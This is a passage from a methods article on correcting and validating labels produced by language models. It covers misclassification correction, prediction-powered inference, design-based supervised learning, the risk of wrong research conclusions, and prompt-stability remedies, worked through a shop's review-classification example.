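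Small samples make the correction unreliable. A random sample of 50 reviews contains about 45 that are not complaints, and prompt A should wrongly flag two or three of them. Even if the shop knows the sensitivity exactly, the corrected share is 15% if the prompt happens to flag none of them and 3% if it flags five. Zero wrong flags and five or more wrong flags each occur in roughly 7% to 10% of samples.

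### Error rates that differ between groups

The correction also fails when the error rates in the sample don't apply to the texts being studied. Suppose the shop compares phones with headphones, and 10% of the reviews of each are complaints. The model's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for phones and 0.85 for headphones. It then labels 13.5% of phone reviews and 22.5% of headphone reviews as complaints. With 1,000 reviews of each product, this difference would be highly significant in a standard test.

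If the shop corrects both figures with the average specificity of 0.90, it gets 4.4% and 15.6%. The false gap grows from 9 to 11.2 points because the correction divides the gap by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, here 0.80. Labelling more reviews with the model would only make the wrong result look more certain. The shop needs a separate labelled sample for each product.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case of this with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the LLM judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's value of $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

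Fiedler recommends checking whether this value differs between the groups, but a shared correction can still give a wrong result even if the groups pass this check. On mathematics questions, the difference in this value between the two models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost equally accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

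Another approach doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a large set of model predictions, and prove that the resulting intervals are valid whatever model made the predictions. For a mean, such as the share of complaints, the estimator is:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

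Here $f(x)$ is the model's label (1 for a complaint, 0 otherwise), $y$ is the staff's label, $N$ is the number of reviews that only the model labelled, and $n$ is the size of the staff's sample. The first term is the share of the $N$ reviews that the model labelled as complaints, and the second is the model's average error in the sample. With 400 staff labels, the model would typically miss 4 complaints and raise 18 false alarms under prompt A, so the estimate is 0.135 + (4 − 18)/400 = 0.10. Under prompt B, the estimate is 0.215 + (8 − 54)/400 = 0.10.

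A poor model can still make this estimate less precise than the staff labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight $\lambda$, chosen from the data:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PP++}} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

The bars are averages, and the subscripts show which reviews each average covers. A weight of 0 uses only the staff labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator. The best weight is about 0.65 for prompt A and 0.35 for prompt B. The table gives approximate 95% margins for 400 reviews labelled by staff and another 10,000 labelled only by the model.

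| Method | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 13.5% ± 0.7 | 21.5% ± 0.8 |
| Staff labels only | 10% ± 2.9 | 10% ± 2.9 |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 10% ± 2.7 | 10% ± 5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 2.4 | 10% ± 3.8 |
| PPI++ | 10% ± 2.0 | 10% ± 2.6 |

Both uncorrected results are wrong, even though they have the narrowest margins. PPI++ is the most precise of the valid methods, as it was in the comparison for yes-or-no labels in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), but its labelled sample must come from the same population as the other reviews. Lee and colleagues show that the original estimator becomes biased if the share of complaints changes between the sample and the new reviews, whereas the correction from sensitivity and specificity still works if those two rates stay the same.

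### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often use labels in a regression, for example to test whether complaints depend on a product's price. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

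The prediction $\hat{g}_i$ comes from a small statistical model that takes the language model's label and other facts about the text as input. This small model is trained on human-labelled texts other than the one it is predicting. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling.

Suppose the staff label 400 of the 10,000 reviews at random, so $\pi_i$ is 0.04, and $\hat{g}_i$ is prompt A's label. A false alarm in the sample then gets the value 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24, and a missed complaint gets 25. These values make no sense for single reviews, but their sum over all the reviews estimates the number of complaints. The model labeled 1,350 reviews as complaints, and the sample contains 4 missed complaints and 18 false alarms, so the estimate is 1,350 + 25 × (4 − 18) = 1,000. Prediction-powered inference gives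 the same answer, but the new method also allows unequal sampling. The shop could label more of the reviews it expects to be difficult, as long as every review has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common each label was in 17 real datasets, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and correcting the estimates with 100 human labels. On misinformation, where Flan-UL2 was 77.6% accurate, the uncorrected intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time and the corrected intervals 96.2%. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using only the human labels. On hate speech, where Flan-UL2 was 35.9% accurate, adding the model's labels hardly reduced the typical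 error, which was 3.6 points with them and 3.7 without.

The method requires accurate human labels and access to the whole collection of texts when the sample is drawn. It corrects totals and regression results but not individual labels, so the shop would still call the wrong customers.

### Wrong conclusions in research

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such errors change a study's outcome. The paper defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

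They collected 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences and ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion drawn from a model's labels as wrong if the human labels on the same texts led to a different one.

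| Model | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. It was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for some models on political ideology. Risk was highest near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, where a few changed labels can change whether a result is significant. High accuracy did not guarantee low risk, since one task had a 50% risk with an F1 score of 0.93.

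Baumann and colleagues also found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. This figure is weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because each task had at least 90 combinations. Even random labels gave a false positive 8% of the time, so 90 independent attempts would almost certainly produce one. But the figure does show why researchers should choose their prompt before seeing the results and report every prompt they tried.

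Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering accounts for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This result doesn't show that wording is harmless, because they measured only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, and their whole statistical model explained just 15% of the variation. The language models they tested are now old, and nobody has repeated the experiment with current ones. On the other hand, they removed texts that annotators disagreed on, which probably made the tasks easier.

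Human labels reduced the risk most. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% with uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%. Choosing the model that did best on the labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points.

Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false positives, but their rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. This seems to conflict with the gains in precision that Egami and colleagues found. One possible reason is that inaccurate model labels add little, while the correction adds some noise.

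### Making the labels more stable

Corrections adjust a total after the model has made its errors. Fuller definitions, voting and training can reduce the errors, or at least make them depend less on the prompt.

Fuller definitions are a good first step, as the experiments by Çelebi and Penczynski showed. Their full prompts had 1,000 to 1,500 words, so each call costs more, but the researchers had to write almost nothing new because they mainly cut material such as greetings and payment details from existing codebooks. *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues, studied 132,000 prompt variants and found that prompts with higher average performance also varied less. Specialist terms and explicit directions helped most.

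*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies for sensitivity to formatting. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, using ten formats that differed in details such as capital letters, spacing and option numbering. The baseline was a prompt with two labelled examples. For each method, they measured the spread, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

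Batch calibration of the label probabilities significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised accuracy in all eight, but it degraded most when 90% of the texts belonged to one class. Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. LoRA training on varied formats greatly improved accuracy but reduced the spread in only one model.

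Taking a majority vote over several formats doesn't need access to probabilities. On ten tasks, this reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. Voting requires one model call for each format.

Another option is to combine labels from several models by vote. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) did this with four models on five tasks, including sentiment and hate speech. The combined labels scored 4.2 F1 points higher than the average single model. However, one model beat the vote on sentiment in all three languages tested, and trained BERT-type models were still more than 10 points ahead on average. The four models were early encoder-decoder models, so the gain may differ today.

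Training a model on many wordings of each task helps, but its performance still depends heavily on the prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. For Llama 3.2 1B, training on several wordings instead of one raised the score with the worst prompt from 0.21 to 0.36, where 1 means a perfect match with the expected answer. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance.

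Training worked best when each step used only one wording. When a step included all the wordings of an example, the different wordings pushed 57% to 64% of the model's weights in conflicting directions. Two more complex methods, which explicitly reward similar behaviour across wordings, were mostly no better. The stability of Strands Decider suggests that some forms of training can help more, but its developers trained it specifically to choose between options.

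| Remedy | Measured benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller definitions | Up to 34 points of accuracy for GPT 5.4, and fewer effects of presentation | Longer prompts; someone has to settle the rules |
| Majority vote over formats | Spread 38% to 44% smaller in two large models | One call per format |
| Vote over four models | 4.2 F1 points above the average model | Four models to run |
| Training on many wordings | Worst-prompt score up from 0.21 to 0.36 in one small model | Training data and computing time; large gaps remain |

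### What voting cannot correct

Voting works when the prompts make different errors. Suppose each prompt has an 80% chance of labelling a review correctly, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. But if each prompt has only a 40% chance, adding prompts makes the vote more stable but less accurate. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%.

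In the earlier example with five phrasings, a vote would always label the battery review "negative", although "mixed" is correct. Adding more prompts won't help if none of them explains how to label such a review.

The same is true of totals. Suppose prompt $j$ reports a share $\hat\theta_j = \theta + b + u_j$, where $b$ is an error common to all the prompts and $u_j$ is an independent error of its own with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $k$ prompts is:

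$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat\theta_j = \theta + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j$$

The last term has a variance of $\sigma^2/k$, so it shrinks as the shop adds prompts, but $b$ stays the same. Only a comparison with human labels can reveal $b$.

### A test procedure

Before relying on a prompt, the shop can test it in six steps:

1. Two members of staff independently label 400 randomly chosen reviews, following written definitions. They settle their disagreements but keep those reviews in the sample and mark them as disputed.
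2. The shop runs its prompt twice on all 400 reviews. The share of labels that change is the baseline for the later steps.
3. Several people each write a prompt from the same definitions without seeing the others' versions. Paraphrases of a single prompt would probably repeat its omissions. Five prompts, each run twice, take 4,000 model calls.
4. The shop reverses the question, for example from "Does this review complain about delivery?" to "Is this review free of complaints about delivery?" The answer should change from yes to no, or from no to yes. This takes another 400 calls.
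5. The shop changes the order of the options. With two options this takes 400 calls, and with more options it can rotate them.
6. The shop reports accuracy (or macro-F1) for every prompt, along with sensitivity, specificity and the share of reviews that changed label in each test. It gives these figures separately for disputed reviews and for any groups it plans to compare.

The shop should write and improve its prompts using reviews other than the 400 test reviews. If it uses the test reviews to pick the best of many prompts, the winning prompt's score will be partly luck.

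The number of reviews depends on the margin of error $E$ that the shop can accept. For a share $s$ and a 95% interval, it is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{E^2}$$

The table shows the numbers needed for a margin of 3 percentage points.

| Quantity | Expected value | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complaints | 10% | 385 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 385 |
| Labels changed by rewording | 5% | 203, without staff labels |
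| Specificity | 95% | 203 that are not complaints |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 385 complaints |
| Any share, if nothing is known about it | 50% | 1,068 |

Sensitivity requires the most labeling to measure. If 10% of reviews are complaints, the staff would have to label about 3,850 random reviews to find 385 complaints. A random sample of 400 reviews would include about 40 complaints, giving a margin of error of roughly 9 points for sensitivity.

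The pattern of results suggests what to fix. If 2% of labels change when the prompt is repeated, 3% when the options are reordered and 12% when the prompt is reworded, the model probably lacks a rule, and the reviews whose labels changed should show which one. If only the reversed question causes many changes, the shop should avoid negated questions. If all the prompts produce the same labels but the staff's labels differ, the prompts share a bias, and the shop needs to revise the definitions or correct its totals.

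### Choosing a classifier

A prompted model suits a shop that has few labelled reviews, expects its categories to change, or receives new kinds of text. A strong model with full instructions is the safest choice. If the shop needs only a single figure, such as the share of last year's reviews that were complaints, 400 reviews labelled by staff may be enough without any model.

A trained encoder is better when the categories are settled, there are thousands of labelled examples and there is a lot of text to classify. The shop still needs to check the encoder regularly, especially on text from new sources.

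The two can also work in sequence, with the encoder labeling every review and passing the ones it is least confident about to a prompted model. Suppose the encoder is 92% accurate on the 80% of reviews where it is most confident and 57% accurate on the rest, which makes 85% overall. If the prompted model gets 70% of the remaining reviews right, overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 87.6%, and the shop pays to run the prompted model on only a fifth of the reviews. The prompted model's accuracy on easy reviews doesn't matter here, so the shop should test it on the reviews that the encoder would pass on. Staff should also check a random sample of the encoder's confident labels, since it can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar product.

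In the opposite sequence, a prompted model labels the training data for an encoder. This saves human labour, but the encoder learns the prompted model's errors, and Lu and Smith found that it also becomes less consistent. The shop should keep the 400 staff labels out of the training data so that it can use them to measure the errors the encoder has learned.
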